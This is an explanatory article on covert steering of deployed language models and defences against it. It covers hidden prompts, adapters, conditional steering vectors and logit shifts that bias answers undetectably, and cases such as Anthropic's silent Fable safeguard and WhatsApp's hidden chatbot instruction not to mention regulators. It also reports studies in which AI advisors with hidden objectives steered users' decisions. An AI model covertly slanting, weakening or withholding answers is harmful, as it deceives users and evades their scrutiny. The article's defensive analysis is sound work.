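# Defences against covert steering of deployed AI models: requirements, responsibility and cost

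## How a deployed model can be changed without retraining it

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Much of its behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that the developer (the company that trained the model) set during training. Its answers also depend on hidden instructions, filters, serving code, a rule for choosing among possible tokens, and the hardware. Together with the weights, these make up the serving stack. Anyone who controls part of the stack can change how the model behaves without changing the weights.

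Steering is any change of this kind made while the model runs. Most of it is ordinary engineering, as when a bank instructs its assistant to talk only about banking. Steering is covert when the person relying on the answer does not learn of it at the time. Defences against covert steering differ in whom or what people must trust, and how well each works depends on where the change enters the stack and what traces it leaves.

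### One request through the serving stack

Suppose someone asks an assistant which accounting software a small firm should buy. The request may first reach a gateway, a service that relays requests between users and the host (the company whose machines run the model). A routing rule there can send the question to a different model from the one whose name the user sees. Routing also has honest uses, such as saving money by sending easy questions to a small model.

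Next, the serving code assembles the text that the model will process. It places a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that users normally do not see, before the question. The simplest form of steering is to add a sentence to this prompt telling the model to favour a certain vendor when the choice is close, which takes no technical skill. The code may also add retrieved text, meaning passages from a search engine or document store that are relevant to the question. Whoever selects the passages can steer the model without giving it any instruction, by supplying good reviews of one product and none of its rival.

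Someone who wants to hide a prompt or retrieved passage risks having it leak, because it is text in the model's context. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security research on hosted models, cites work in which simple text queries reliably extracted system prompts, including those of production systems.

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that the host loads beside the main ones, so it leaves no text to inspect. Engineers make adapters by parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT), which trains the extra weights and leaves the main weights frozen. The host can load an adapter for one customer and omit it for the next. The computation uses both sets of weights, but the main weights file stays identical, so a check of that file alone will miss the adapter.

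It is also possible to intervene in the computation directly. A model such as Meta's Llama 3.1 8B passes text through 32 successive layers, and at each layer it represents a token as a list of 4,096 numbers, its activations. A steering vector is a list of the same length that someone adds to the activations to push the output in a chosen direction. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, write the operation as

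h′ = h + αv

where h stands for the activations at the chosen layer, v for the steering vector and α for the strength of the push. To find v, one runs the model on contrasting examples and extracts the direction in which the activations differ. For a vector that makes a model refuse requests, Lee and colleagues combined 100 ordinary instructions with 100 typical openings of a refusal or a compliant reply, which gave 10,000 contrasting pairs. They then took the first principal component, the direction along which the recorded activations vary most.

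Too large an α makes the text incoherent, and too small an α may do nothing. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) reports that a single fixed strength often works poorly across varied inputs, and *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites evidence that a vector that works on some inputs can fail or even have the opposite effect on others. Someone steering covertly would have to tune the vector carefully, or strange answers might reveal the steering.

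After the last layer, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities: raise e to the power of each logit, then divide by the sum of the results. A logit shift alters the scores just before this step. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, writes it as

z′ = z + λs

where z stands for the logits, s for a score that some outside rule gives each token, and λ for the strength. The effect is to multiply each token's probability by e^(λs) and then rescale, so that the total is one again.

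A small change to one token's logit can noticeably shift what a model recommends. Suppose the next token must be one of two product names with equal logits, so that each has a 50% chance. Adding 0.5 to one logit raises that product's probability to e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + 1), which is 1.65 / 2.65, or about 62%. Over a million such answers, the favoured product gains about 122,000 recommendations. Its rival still appears in the remaining 38%, and a user who asks once still receives a sensible recommendation. The shift leaves no missing answer for a tester to find, unlike outright censorship, which sets a token's probability to zero.

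Camargo calls the commercial version Probability Placement, meaning undisclosed commercial influence inside what looks like an assistant's own judgement. It could affect which product comes first, which adjectives describe it, or whose drawbacks the answer mentions. The operator could also vary the strength λ according to what it knows about the user. Other researchers had already designed auctions in which advertisers bid for influence over token probabilities, but those designs openly produce advertising.

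Finally, the sampling rule picks a token, and the loop repeats with that token added to the text. A filter may still block or rewrite the finished answer.

| Point of intervention | Do the model's weights change? | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Routing to another model | No, but other weights produce the answer | Routing logs; possibly a different style or level of skill |
| Hidden system prompt | No | Text in the context, which users can sometimes extract |
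| Retrieved text | No | Passages in the context, sometimes visible as citations |
| Adapter | The main weights do not; extra weights join them | An additional file on the host's machines |
| Steering vector | No | No text; a small file and a setting in the serving code |
| Logit shift | No | No text; a rule in the serving code, and altered token probabilities where the host reveals them |

Steering vectors and logit shifts thus leave nothing in the context that a user could get the model to reveal. They can still be detected, according to Camargo, through timing measurements, access to token probabilities, controlled comparisons and inspection of the machines. A black-box test, which uses only requests and answers, can show that behaviour has shifted, but Camargo proves that it cannot in general reveal the mechanism. Camargo's conceptual paper establishes that undisclosed steering is feasible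 but offers no evidence that any major provider practises it.

### The running example: a vector for flagged requests only

The following case is a hard test for any defence. An assistant runs on a 32-layer model. A classifier flags requests for advice on buying accounting software, and for those requests only, the serving code adds a steering vector at layer 15 that favours one vendor. The unmodified model handles every other request. The weights file matches the original, no adapter is present, and the system prompt contains nothing suspicious. Standard benchmarks give the expected scores because they are unlikely to contain questions the classifier would flag.

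None of this requires new research. Lee and colleagues built the conditional version in 2024, as a way to make models refuse selectively. They add a second vector, c, which captures a kind of request, and a switch, f:

h′ = h + f(sim(h, proj_c h)) · αv

The term in brackets measures how closely the current activations match c. If the similarity passes a threshold, f equals 1 and the model receives the push for the rest of the answer. Otherwise f equals 0 and the model receives no push. With an unconditional refusal vector, a small Qwen model refused even to name two countries that use the euro. With the condition added, it answered that question and still refused to write a story glorifying suicide. Lee and colleagues say that most of their experiments take less than an hour to replicate.

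Putting such a vector into production used to be awkward, because the engines that run models at scale gave operators no easy access to activations. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a plug-in from IBM that provides this access in vLLM, a major open-source engine. The plug-in adds inference hooks, which are points in the serving code where someone can read or change the computation as it runs. The operator sets the steering method, the strength, the layers and the location of the vector in a configuration file, and can override these settings for a single request. An operator who combined this override with a classifier would have nearly everything required to carry out the running example.

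A steering vector adds little to a model's size or running time. At two bytes per number, a vector of 4,096 numbers takes up about 8 kilobytes, compared with about 16 gigabytes for the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) measured generation times with a simple steering vector at 1.00 and 1.03 times the normal figure on two small models. Those were diffusion language models, which generate text differently from most chat assistants, so the figures carry over only roughly. But the method requires just one addition per layer in both kinds of model, so a user would probably not notice the delay.

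### The same machinery in open use

These tools have legitimate uses. Lee and colleagues propose their switch for rules such as refusing hate speech or keeping a legal assistant to legal questions. The plug-in that Ko and colleagues describe can also read activations without altering them, for instance to detect prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a document that the model will process.

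Watermarking is even closer to the logit example. In the scheme that Camargo takes as a precedent, the serving code pseudorandomly divides the vocabulary into preferred and other tokens and makes the preferred ones more likely to be sampled, so that a detector can later recognise the text as machine-made. In the formula z′ = z + λs, a watermark and a paid preference differ only in where s comes from. A rule against all changes to activations or logits would ban safety features and watermarks as well as covert steering.

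Disclosure is a better dividing line, though it comes in degrees. A provider may leave steering out of every policy, document and notice, or it may announce a category of steering and hide each instance. For example, its published policy might state that it adjusts some answers for safety, while the reader cannot tell whether a particular answer was adjusted. Both kinds are covert, since the reader is not told when steering happens, but they call for different remedies. An auditor can check whether steering stayed within an announced category, but has no declared policy against which to check wholly undisclosed steering. The announced kind also includes some fairly harmless practices, such as a watermark that a company describes on its website but does not mention beside each answer.

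### How people respond to a lean they cannot see

All this would matter less if people noticed when an assistant leaned one way, and experts seem the most likely to notice. People usually assume that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the important decisions themselves, according to *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The research behind that article tests the assumption directly.

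In the trial reported in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave a realistic analysis task to 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with causes and effects. The practitioners had to estimate what an advisory programme had achieved for the farms in a fictional cooperative and recommend either rolling it out or ending it. They worked for about an hour with Claude Code, a coding agent, running on the model Claude Opus 4.8.

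The task contained four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. Turner (2026) reproduces the design in *AI advice and expert judgment*. Participants had to decide whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, whether to adjust for differences in levels or compare changes over time (difference-in-differences), whether to study all member farms or only the enrolled ones, and whether to weight farms by production or count them equally. For each decision, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option a hidden system prompt would instruct the agent to favour. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the prompt also included instructions to remain honest, to falsify no data and to change position if the data clearly contradicted it.

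Participants followed the agent's lean on 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with 50% expected by chance. The coin flip that assigned the lean therefore moved the probability of choosing a given option by 72 percentage points. When the agent disagreed with participants who had already taken a side, 60% of them switched. When justifying their choices afterwards, 77% of participants repeated the agent's arguments, some almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. KIberblick adds that nobody suspected the agent had been assigned a lean.

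The direct effect on the final recommendation was weaker, at 17 percentage points, and was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). However, the four analytical leans alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. Herdağdelen and colleagues label that analysis exploratory, so it deserves less weight than the 86% figure. If the result holds up, someone could influence a conclusion without mentioning it, by steering the choices that lead to it.

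Several features of the study may limit how far its result generalises. It used one task with synthetic data, and its participants knew the methods but were new to the subject. Nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis, and the team registered its analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, observes that the stakes were fairly low and the task fairly neutral in its values, and suspects that people are harder to influence on work that matters more to them. The steering also came from a prompt, and a steering vector might produce a clumsier bias. The trial therefore measures how people respond to a hidden preference, but not how well each technical method can create one.

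A model has preferences even when nobody is covertly steering it. KIberblick reports that, in a check with no assigned lean, the agent settled on the same five options in 91% of runs. Covert steering replaces the model's existing default with one that somebody chose for the occasion.

Both options in Anthropic's trial were defensible, so following the agent was not an error. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2026, that tested steering towards inferior options. The 233 participants rated their options in everyday decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling criticism at work, before and after consulting an AI advisor. Two of the three advisors had a hidden objective to promote an inferior option.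 They multiplied the odds that people would prefer it by roughly five to eight, with shifts of up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions. Between 76% and 87% of participants, depending on the advisor and the kind of decision, still described these advisors as helpful, so user satisfaction is a poor way to detect steering.

### Who could install the vector

Four parties could be responsible for the change in the running example, and a defence that stops one may not stop the others. A rogue employee or an intruder acts against the company's wishes and needs access to the serving code or its configuration. The developer's management can order the change as policy, and the staff who would normally approve or refuse changes report to it.

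The host may be a different company from the developer, especially where the developer has published the weights for anyone to run. Zhou and colleagues cite an audit from mid-2024 of nine commercial providers serving four of Meta's Llama models. At 11 of 31 endpoints, the distribution of outputs differed from that of Meta's reference weights. A model's name is therefore a weak guarantee of what the host is running. However, the audit falls well short of showing covert steering towards a goal, because a host that compresses the weights to save money can also shift the outputs.

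A gateway can do less because it cannot change activations on the host's machines. It could add the vector only by diverting flagged requests to a machine of its own. But it can still insert hidden text, choose another model or rewrite the answer before passing it on. A business that builds an app on someone else's model is in the same position, because it is both a customer of the host and a gateway to its own users.

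Security research has paid these parties relatively little attention. Of the 120 studies that Zhou and colleagues coded, 44.2% focus on behavioural integrity, which mainly concerns outsiders who make a model break its rules. Another 13.3% focus on service integrity (whether customers get the model and billing they contracted for), availability and cost, or accountability. Zhou and colleagues write that in most work centred on the model, researchers assume the provider is trustworthy.

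### Hashes, commitments and attestation

Several defences against these parties use the same few tools. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, which serves as the file's fingerprint. Changing a single bit of the file produces an entirely different fingerprint, and if the hash function is sound, nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same fingerprint. Two people with copies of a 16-gigabyte weights file can therefore check that the copies match by comparing 64 characters.

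A commitment is a published fingerprint that fixes a file or setting without revealing it. For example, a company can commit to its system prompt while keeping the wording private. If an auditor later obtains the prompt, they can hash it to check whether it is the one the company committed to. For short texts, the company adds random characters before hashing so that outsiders cannot discover the text by hashing guesses until one matches. Companies can enter commitments in a transparency log, a public record that they can add to but whose existing entries nobody can secretly change or remove. The log then shows when a setting changed. A commitment alone does not show that the machine answering requests uses the committed file.

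Hardware can help to close that gap. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor mode that isolates a program from the machine's operator and can report which program is running. Attestation is the report itself: a statement, signed with a key held in the hardware, of which code and settings the machine has loaded. Camargo sketches what such a statement could contain for a language model:

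R = Sign_K(H(θ), H(I), H(S), H(C), t)

Here H denotes a hash, K the signing key, θ the weights, I the policy for changing activations and logits, S the sampling settings, C the serving code and t the time. In the running example, an attestation of θ alone would reveal no change, because the weights are untouched. The vector would show up only if the signed statement also covered I and C, and if someone compared their hashes with those of a version that a reviewer had examined. Even then, as Camargo stresses, a valid signature establishes only that the declared policy ran, and people must still judge whether that policy was fair.

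## Telling users when a model is being steered

The simplest defence against covert steering is a rule that whoever steers a model must tell the user. It follows directly from the definition of covert steering and requires no cryptography or special hardware. People who want notice to be the main defence think that users who know someone has altered an answer can protect themselves by asking elsewhere, discounting the answer or complaining. They do not necessarily object to steering itself. Opponents argue that some steering works only while its targets are unaware of it, much as a bank does not tell customers which transfers will trigger its fraud checks.

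In June 2026 Anthropic applied the second view to one of its safeguards, then abandoned it about two days later. The company's written policy and its written reasons for dropping it are an unusually clear record of the arguments.

### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, but runs with extra safeguards. Classifiers flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training another model on Fable's answers). An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged requests instead, and the user saw a message about the switch.

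*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) points out that the launch announcement listed those safeguards but omitted another, which appeared only in the 319-page system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and protections. This safeguard covered requests aimed at what Anthropic called frontier LLM development, such as designing chips for machine learning or building software for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's original wording, which said the safeguard "will not be visible to the user" and would work through "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". The company expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Apart from its purpose, the safeguard is very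 nearly the same as the running example.

An average of 0.03% is compatible with a large effect on a few customers. Suppose that 0.1% of organisations sent nearly all the affected requests. If those organisations accounted for only 0.1% of total traffic, the safeguard would have weakened about 30% of their requests. If they were heavy users who accounted for 10% of traffic, the figure would be about 0.3%. We cannot tell from Anthropic's estimate which is closer to the truth, and an organisation could not easily tell from the answers it received whether it was affected.

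Some press reports described a different mechanism: Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, and Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* both reported that Fable quietly handed requests to a weaker model. Anthropic had ruled this out in the original card, which also treated distillation as a separate matter with a visible safeguard. The mistake matters to anyone trying to detect such a change, because searching the routing logs would not reveal a vector. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), as revised after the episode, describes the first version of the intervention as a "runtime modification" of the model's capabilities and adds that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures. Such failures can reveal steering, though Anthropic does not specify which method caused them.

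Late on 10 June, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8, with a message each time, and developers using the API (the interface software uses to send requests to the model) would receive a reason for the refusal. The company said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised, but it kept the restriction. The system card's changelog records the replacement under 11 June. The revised section gives no estimate of how much traffic the visible version affects and no longer contains the original wording, which survives because Willison and others copied it.

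### The case for hiding a safeguard

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic explained why it originally chose an invisible safeguard. According to the statement, people can probe a visible safeguard, so the company has to make it robust, which takes time. An invisible safeguard can target a narrower set of requests. Anthropic could therefore launch quickly with very few false positives, meaning harmless requests that a classifier flags by mistake.

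The argument for not telling users is that someone who sees every block learns something about where the boundary lies, and can reword a request until it gets through. To catch the reworded versions, the company has to block a wider range of requests, including many harmless ones. If the model instead answers every request, but gives somewhat worse answers to those the classifier flags, the person probing has no clear signal to work from. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* adds that automated methods for defeating safeguards depend on feedback from each attempt, and that a subtly worse answer is much harder to grade than a refusal.

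Anthropic was also concerned about users who would ignore its rules. Its terms of service already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, but a contract mainly restrains people who intend to keep it. A spokesperson quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez said the safeguards protect the lead of the United States and its allies in advanced chips and the software that runs them. For example, Claude should not help foreign adversaries optimise their own chips.

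It is unclear whether the steering would have stayed hidden from such users. In the comments under *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, one reader argued that Chinese developers would study the pattern for a few hours and then treat a weakened answer like a refusal. Another doubted this, because someone who has never seen the full model's work has nothing to compare the answer with. How easily users could detect the steering probably depends on the task. A user who wants a chip to run faster can time the result, but advice on organising a large training run takes much longer to check.

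If hidden safeguards resist probing better, that is also a reason to use them against cyberattacks, where the harm seems greater. The case for hiding them looks even stronger for distillation, because a rival who trains on Fable's answers can discard visible refusals but would not know which answers had been quietly weakened. Yet Anthropic chose visible fallbacks for both. It had evidently decided that it could accept the drawbacks of visibility there, so the security argument alone does not explain why AI development needed different treatment.

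### What users lose when a safeguard is hidden

Some critics objected to Anthropic withholding help with AI research at all, and notifying users does not address that objection. Jeremy Howard, a cofounder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed that the lab with the best model refrain from using it for frontier work while everyone else has access. Willison welcomed the reversal but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

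Critics objected separately to the concealment, which they thought broke the basic expectation, described by Fortune (2026), that a tool will either do what the user asks or make clear that it won't. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called the plan "shockingly hostile". The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, writing in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned". Lambert found the visible filters frustrating but within Anthropic's rights, and asked why Anthropic had not used them for AI research too. The inconsistency made him suspect that the hidden safeguard had more to do with Anthropic's competitive position than with safety. He praised Anthropic's quick reversal but wrote that it did not fully repair the broken trust.

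*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* makes the more practical objection that errors are harder to correct when a safeguard is silent. When users can see that a filter has misfired, they complain, and their complaints have helped Anthropic make its filters more precise. With a silent safeguard, nobody knows there is anything to report, so the company loses both the information and much of the incentive to improve. The safeguard could also spread to new subjects without outsiders noticing, because they might see the model getting worse at something but could not tell a wider safeguard from an ordinary decline in quality.

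In the same week, a journalist at Understanding AI asked Fable "What is protein?" and the visible biology filter sent the question to Opus 4.8. Shortly afterwards, the same question received a normal answer. The journalist's complaint may or may not have prompted the repair, but the visible switch let the journalist see the error. A commenter under *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* reported that the new visible safeguard moved their work to Opus 4.8 while Fable was checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper. The work was still good enough that the commenter would not have noticed the switch without the message.

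The uncertainty also affects people who never trigger the safeguard. The post's writer asked friends in AI safety research, whose work often involves training models or studying their internals, whether their projects would trigger it. Almost none could tell, and they became extremely hesitant to use Fable. Anthropic's 0.03% figure therefore leaves out the work that people took elsewhere or checked twice because they could no longer rule out interference, an effect that is hard to measure. This argument seems stronger than the complaint about Anthropic's motives, because it applies even if the company had chosen its targets well.

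### What visible safeguards cost

Fable also provides some evidence of how often visible filters affect users. In the launch announcement, which Interconnects quotes, Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback. That upper limit is far above 0.03%, but the two figures are not directly comparable because one counts sessions and the other traffic, and because the visible filters covered cybersecurity and biology, which are much broader subjects than building frontier models.

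The benchmarks in the system card allow a closer comparison, because Fable and Mythos share their weights. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 coding tasks in a command-line environment, 20.9% of Fable's trials triggered a safety refusal and continued with Opus 4.8. Fable scored 84.3% and Mythos 88.0%. On SWE-bench Pro, another coding test, Fable scored 80% and Mythos 80.3%. How much performance users lose therefore depends on how close their work is to a guarded subject.

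Anthropic soon widened the filters further, after Amazon researchers found a way round the cybersecurity safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic writes that it deliberately sets such classifiers to catch some requests that are probably benign, and that it made this margin much larger for Fable than for any earlier launch.

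This fits Anthropic's claim that a visible safeguard has to be broader, but doesn't prove it, because the company's account doesn't indicate that the notices helped the Amazon researchers. The drawback may also shrink as classifiers improve. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, the later model Claude Opus 5 hands cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 less often than Fable does.

### WhatsApp's hidden instructions

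Anthropic had announced its policy and hidden only the individual instances. A case that came to light in October 2026 involved WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, which had apparently not meant to publish its instructions at all. Saltman (2026), in *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator*, describes reading all 545 pages linked from WhatsApp's help centre and finding, on 80 of them, 102 blocks of text that were never displayed on screen. Most of the blocks were harmless. WhatsApp told WIRED that they were instructions for its support chatbot and that a bug, since fixed, had put them in the pages.

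One block concerned people who could not delete their account because they had lost their phone or number. It told the chatbot to explain when WhatsApp would delete the account automatically, and continued: "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority." Another applied when a user mentioned a lawyer, a lawsuit or a court. It barred the chatbot from citing privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), even if the user had brought them up. But WhatsApp's privacy policy for Europe tells users they can complain to a regulator.

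WhatsApp said it wants its chatbots to give advice about WhatsApp, not legal advice. That is a reasonable justification for the instruction about lawsuits, which also directed users to a qualified legal professional. It fits the account-deletion instruction less well, since mentioning that a regulator exists is hardly legal advice. The hidden text shows what WhatsApp wanted from the chatbot, but not how often its answers left something out as a result. Rijo (2026), in *WhatsApp help pages hid 102 AI orders, one barring regulator referrals*, also asks how long the instructions had been live.

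WhatsApp removed the text between 15 and 18 October. As with Anthropic's system card, the evidence survives in other people's copies. InternetUA's *Скандальний злив коду* (2026) reports that WIRED's journalists confirmed the instructions in archived pages from 9 October. The bug had, in effect, published part of a system prompt. A user of the chatbot would probably not have noticed that an answer left out a regulator, but the omission was obvious to someone who could read the instruction.

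### What a system of notices would include

A provider would keep a public register of the kinds of intervention it uses. Each entry would list the requests that trigger the intervention, the method, the intended effect, the share of traffic affected, and the start and end dates. Anthropic's original description of the Fable safeguard contained most of this, but few people would look for it on page 13 of a system card, and the company later overwrote it. Keeping the register in a transparency log would preserve old entries. The main burden is staff time. An entry also gives little help to evaders, because it shows that a safeguard exists but not where its boundary lies. Even someone who favours hidden safeguards could accept a register, as Anthropic in effect did.

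Readers can't tell from the register whether a particular answer was steered, so the host would also attach a flag and a reason code to each steered answer. Fable's revised safeguard works much like this. Anthropic's own apps show which model handled the request. In the API, a blocked request returns a structured category, and if a developer has turned on automatic fallback, the response records that another model answered. However, a business that builds an app on the API decides whether to pass this information on to its users. If it does not, those users are still relying on covertly steered answers, even though the host has disclosed the steering to the business.

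Nearly every answer follows some system prompt, so flagging every steered answer would soon make the flags meaningless. It would make sense to leave standing arrangements, such as ordinary prompts and watermarks, to the register, and to flag changes that the serving code makes only for certain requests, as well as any change that favours a third party. The provider would normally apply this rule to its own interventions, which gives it some room to decide that an awkward one needs no flag.

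Choosing how specific a reason code should be involves the same trade-off as choosing whether to show a block. A specific code such as "frontier AI development" helps an honest researcher contest a mistake, but it also shows an evader which classifier to work around. A vague code such as "policy" protects the safeguard but gives the researcher little information with which to contest the decision. A provider could compromise by sending customers a monthly list of affected requests. This would expose errors while giving slower feedback to anyone testing what triggers the safeguard, but it would come too late for customers who had already acted on a weakened answer.

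Whoever writes a system prompt can publish it. Anthropic began doing this for its Claude apps in 2024, and xAI followed in 2025 after an unauthorised change to the prompt of its chatbot Grok. A business may regard its prompt as a trade secret, and publication can help people who want to get round the instructions. Users often manage to extract prompts anyway, which makes these drawbacks smaller than they look. The bigger weakness is that a published prompt may not reveal all the steering. A company can publish its standard prompt accurately while its serving code adds another sentence to flagged requests, and a steering vector does not appear in any prompt.

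### What a missing notice tells the reader

A notice that does appear is fairly believable, because a provider gains little by falsely admitting that it weakened or slanted an answer. The harder problem is how to read an answer without one. Let p be the share of answers that the provider steers in a way that calls for a flag, and d the share of those answers that it actually flags. If it never raises a false flag, the probability that an unflagged answer involved such steering is

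p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

With p at 3% and d at 90%, this is about 0.3%. If the provider flags nothing, it is 3%. The reader sees the same unmarked answer in both cases and can't work out d from it.

In the running example, p is 100% for questions about accounting software, and d is zero if the operator wants to keep the vector secret. Every recommendation then looks like one from an honest provider. An honest operator would list the vector in its register as a commercial preference and flag each answer it affected. That would remove much of the vector's commercial value, which comes from presenting a preference as neutral advice, so an operator paid by a vendor has a strong incentive not to disclose it.

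Notice can still constrain employees who use a company's normal tools. If the code that applies a steering vector also writes the flag, an employee who adds a vector in the usual way reveals it, and would have to tamper with the code to hide it. Other parties can avoid notice more easily. A gateway can delete the host's flag before passing on the answer, and a host that runs a developer's published weights may never attach one. Management can order staff to turn the flag off. Public pressure changed Anthropic's policy within about two days, but only because Anthropic had written the policy down. A company that discloses nothing avoids that pressure until a leak or a bug exposes it, unless the law requires disclosure or its own staff can block the change.

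## Access controls and approvals inside the developer

Before a company can steer its model covertly, somebody has to change a prompt, a configuration file, a piece of serving code or something similar. Security engineers argue that such changes can enter in only a few places, and that a company can lock those places as a bank locks its payment systems, so that nobody can alter them alone or without leaving a record. Users then rely on the company's procedures rather than on its willingness to send notices.

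Access controls and approvals inside the developer can stop a change before it affects an answer, and customers don't have to do anything. Large technology companies already use the necessary tools on other software. These controls work best against a rogue employee or an intruder with a stolen password, and much less well against a company's own management.

### Where someone could install a change

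Engineers who want to lock a serving stack first need to list where code or data can alter an answer. PyTorch, a library that many language models run on, lets a programmer attach a function called a forward hook to any layer. The hook runs whenever the layer produces an output, and anything it returns replaces that output. A hook that adds a steering vector at layer 15 takes a few lines of Python, and any code in the same process can register it.

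The vLLM engine runs on PyTorch and adds its own entry points. A general plug-in is an ordinary Python package containing a function that vLLM calls at startup in every process. Hugging Face's *How to Build a vLLM Plugin* lists patching the engine's internals as one use of that function. vLLM (2025) promotes the plug-in system as a way to make "surgical-level code overrides" without altering the engine's source code. This is convenient for engineers, but a reviewer could compare every file of the engine with the official release, find no difference and still miss the override.

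Logits processors are plug-ins that modify token scores. An operator can name one on the command line when starting the server, but vLLM's *Custom Logits Processors* explains that vLLM also automatically loads any that an installed package advertises in its metadata. An attacker may therefore only need to get a package into the list of software that the server installs. Nobody can add a processor once the engine has started, so startup is a convenient time for defenders to check. However, a running processor can take new arguments with every request. The example in the documentation forces the model to produce one particular token, which the request specifies.

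The default settings offer little protection. For most groups of plug-ins, vLLM loads every plug-in it finds unless the operator sets an allowlist. Only plug-ins that add new web addresses to the server stay off until the operator names them, because they could expose it to attack over the network. This is a sensible precaution against outsiders, but a steering plug-in doesn't need a web address. In the serving framework Dynamo, a built-in hook for logits processors stays off unless someone sets an environment variable, according to NVIDIA's *Logits Processing*. The inventory therefore has to include environment variables as well as files.

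Operators can have vLLM load adapters at startup, or enable a setting that lets a web request load one into a running server. Prompts and routing rules are usually stored outside vLLM, in databases or configuration files that more people can edit.

| Place | What someone could change there | When the change takes effect | Likely owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt store, and the code that assembles prompts | Hidden instructions | Next request | Product team |
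| Routing rules | Which model answers | Next request | Gateway team |
| Adapter folder | Extra weights | At startup, or while running if the operator allows it | Fine-tuning team |
| PyTorch forward hook | Activations at any layer | Once code in the process registers it | Serving team |
| Logits processor | Token scores | At startup, though its arguments can change with each request | Serving team |
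| General plug-in | Any part of the engine | At startup | Serving team |

### From an edit to a running model

Google has long applied this kind of control to its other software. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes how the company checks programs before they can run on Borg, the system that manages jobs in its data centres. The checks are meant to stop any employee from reaching user data alone, whether that employee is malicious, has made a mistake or has had a password stolen. Google has since put the main ideas into an open specification, Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), that other companies can adopt. A model provider could apply the same sequence of checks to every place listed in the table.

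The next step after the inventory is least privilege, which means giving people only the access that their jobs require. At Google, only the employees who run a service can deploy or modify jobs under its identity. Limiting the number of people with access reduces the risk of misuse. As a rough illustration, if 50 people can edit the serving configuration, and each has a 1% chance per year of deliberately abusing that access or losing an account to an intruder, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. With five people it is about 5%.

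Requiring a second person's approval reduces the risk further. Google treats code review as a form of multi-party authorisation, and at least one engineer other than the author must approve most of its source code. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 1% chance of gaining control of each of five accounts. Requiring two accounts instead of one cuts the attacker's chance of controlling enough of them from 5% to about 0.1%. This calculation assumes that each account is compromised independently, which would not hold if a manager told all five people to make the change.

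Google's default rules also cover configuration, so nobody can change a service's command-line flags or parameters without review. This would matter in the running example because a company that reviewed only its code could miss the vector's settings.

Reviewers can read a prompt, but they can't tell what a steering vector will do by reading its 4,096 numbers. Compiled programs are also hard to review, so Google uses verifiable builds. An isolated system compiles the program and signs a record of the source code it used, so that reviewers can judge the source code instead of the binary. A provider could do the same for steering vectors by having the build system compute each vector from a stored set of contrasting examples. In the running example, a reviewer who opened that set would see a long list of prompts paired with praise for one accounting package.

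Google acknowledges that human review before deployment suits some work poorly, including the iterative development of machine-learning code. It says it uses other controls for that work but doesn't specify them. Google also applies looser rules to jobs that can't reach sensitive data. A model provider could similarly let researchers experiment freely with steering vectors on machines that never receive customers' requests.

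An approved change then needs a signature, so that the serving machines can verify it. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. The tool hashes each file in a model's folder, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. Before loading the model, the server recomputes the hashes and checks the signature. If the company keeps its adapters, vectors and settings in the same folder, one signature covers them all.

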